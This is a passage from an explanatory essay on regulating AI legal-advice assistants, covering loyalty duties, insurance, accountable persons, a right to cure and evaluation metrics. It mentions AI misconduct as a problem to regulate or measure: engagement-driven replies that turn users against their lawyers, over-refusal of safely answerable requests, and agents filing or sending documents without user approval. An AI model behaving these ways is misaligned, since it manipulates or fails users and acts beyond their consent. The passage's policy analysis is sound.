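Lange argues that a developer breaches the duty of loyalty when its interest in keeping users engaged shapes the assistant's replies at their expense, even if nobody can show that a user was harmed. Likewise, a trustee who invests a client's money in her own business does wrong even if the investment pays off. Lange recommends that companies separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, and let independent reviewers examine training. This could weaken the incentive to build an assistant that tells an angry client her lawyer is gaslighting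 her.

Lange applies the duty only to assistants that people use over a long period, so a tenant who first opens a chatbot to ask about an eviction notice might not be covered. Lange also acknowledges objections to similar proposals, including that they would be hard to enforce across millions of users and might displace stronger regulation. The measures concern how companies organise themselves and would not give the tenant a way to claim compensation.

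Insurance provides money for compensation. Some regulators at Bednarz and colleagues' workshops wanted to require it, although Colorado does not. An insurer would also have a financial reason to ask for error rates before setting a price. But liability insurance normally pays only when the company is legally responsible, so it does little for a user whose contract waives her claims or whose state recognises no duty to her. It works best with a ban on such waivers, like the one North Carolina imposes on document websites.

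An **accountable-person rule** gives regulators a specific person to hold responsible. The group that drafted Colorado's policy thought requiring a lawyer's oversight would make it easier to act if a tool harmed people. It left some questions open, including whether a lawyer who takes the role might break the profession's ethics rules. Legal training also doesn't qualify someone to test software, and workshop participants suggested allowing other kinds of experts. The company should be liable as well, because one person could not compensate thousands of tenants harmed by a faulty update.

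Bednarz and colleagues also discuss a **right to cure**, which would give a provider notice of a problem and time to fix it before prosecution. The provider might have to limit the damage immediately, such as by switching off its deadline calculator. Wilful or repeated violations would not qualify, and users could still bring claims for harm already done. A right to cure would address over-refusal better than immunity would, because a company could admit and correct a mistake without risking the whole service.

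A service that gives personal advice probably most needs the combination of a legally liable company, insurance to pay claims and a named person with the power to stop the system. A duty of loyalty would matter more for general assistants that people use every day. A safe harbour makes sense as a reward for accepting these obligations.

### How to measure whether it works

Counting how often an assistant gives legal advice would not test this procedure, which deliberately allows such advice. Better measures would include:

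- **Missing facts:** in test cases that leave out a decisive fact, how often the assistant asks for it before making a recommendation.
- **Deadlines:** how often the date is right, with separate figures for dates that are too late, which do the most harm.
- **Escalation:** how many emergencies the assistant misses and how many false alarms it raises, including for users who describe the problem indirectly.
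- **Over-refusal:** the share of refused or deferred requests that independent experts think it could safely have answered.
- **Referrals:** how many users reach the person or office that the assistant suggested.
- **Actions:** how often an agent files, signs or sends something that the user did not approve, which should be never.

Testers should examine whole conversations, because referrals become less common after the first reply. They should also check any software they use for scoring. In Escher and colleagues' audit, two people who labelled the same replies had an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The model that labelled the full set of replies had an agreement score of only about 0.6 with each person. That may be good enough to compare chatbots, but an expert should read any reply that could lead to someone losing their home.

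Detecting rare mistakes requires larger samples than Utah's 20-file audits. If reviewers checked 299 randomly chosen cases and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below 1%. They would have to repeat the check for each type of case, and again after any major change to the model.

None of these figures would show whether users end up better off. A court could test that by randomly offering some tenants the assistant and others its existing self-help pages, then comparing how many in each group file on time, how many lose by default and how many are still in their homes six months later.
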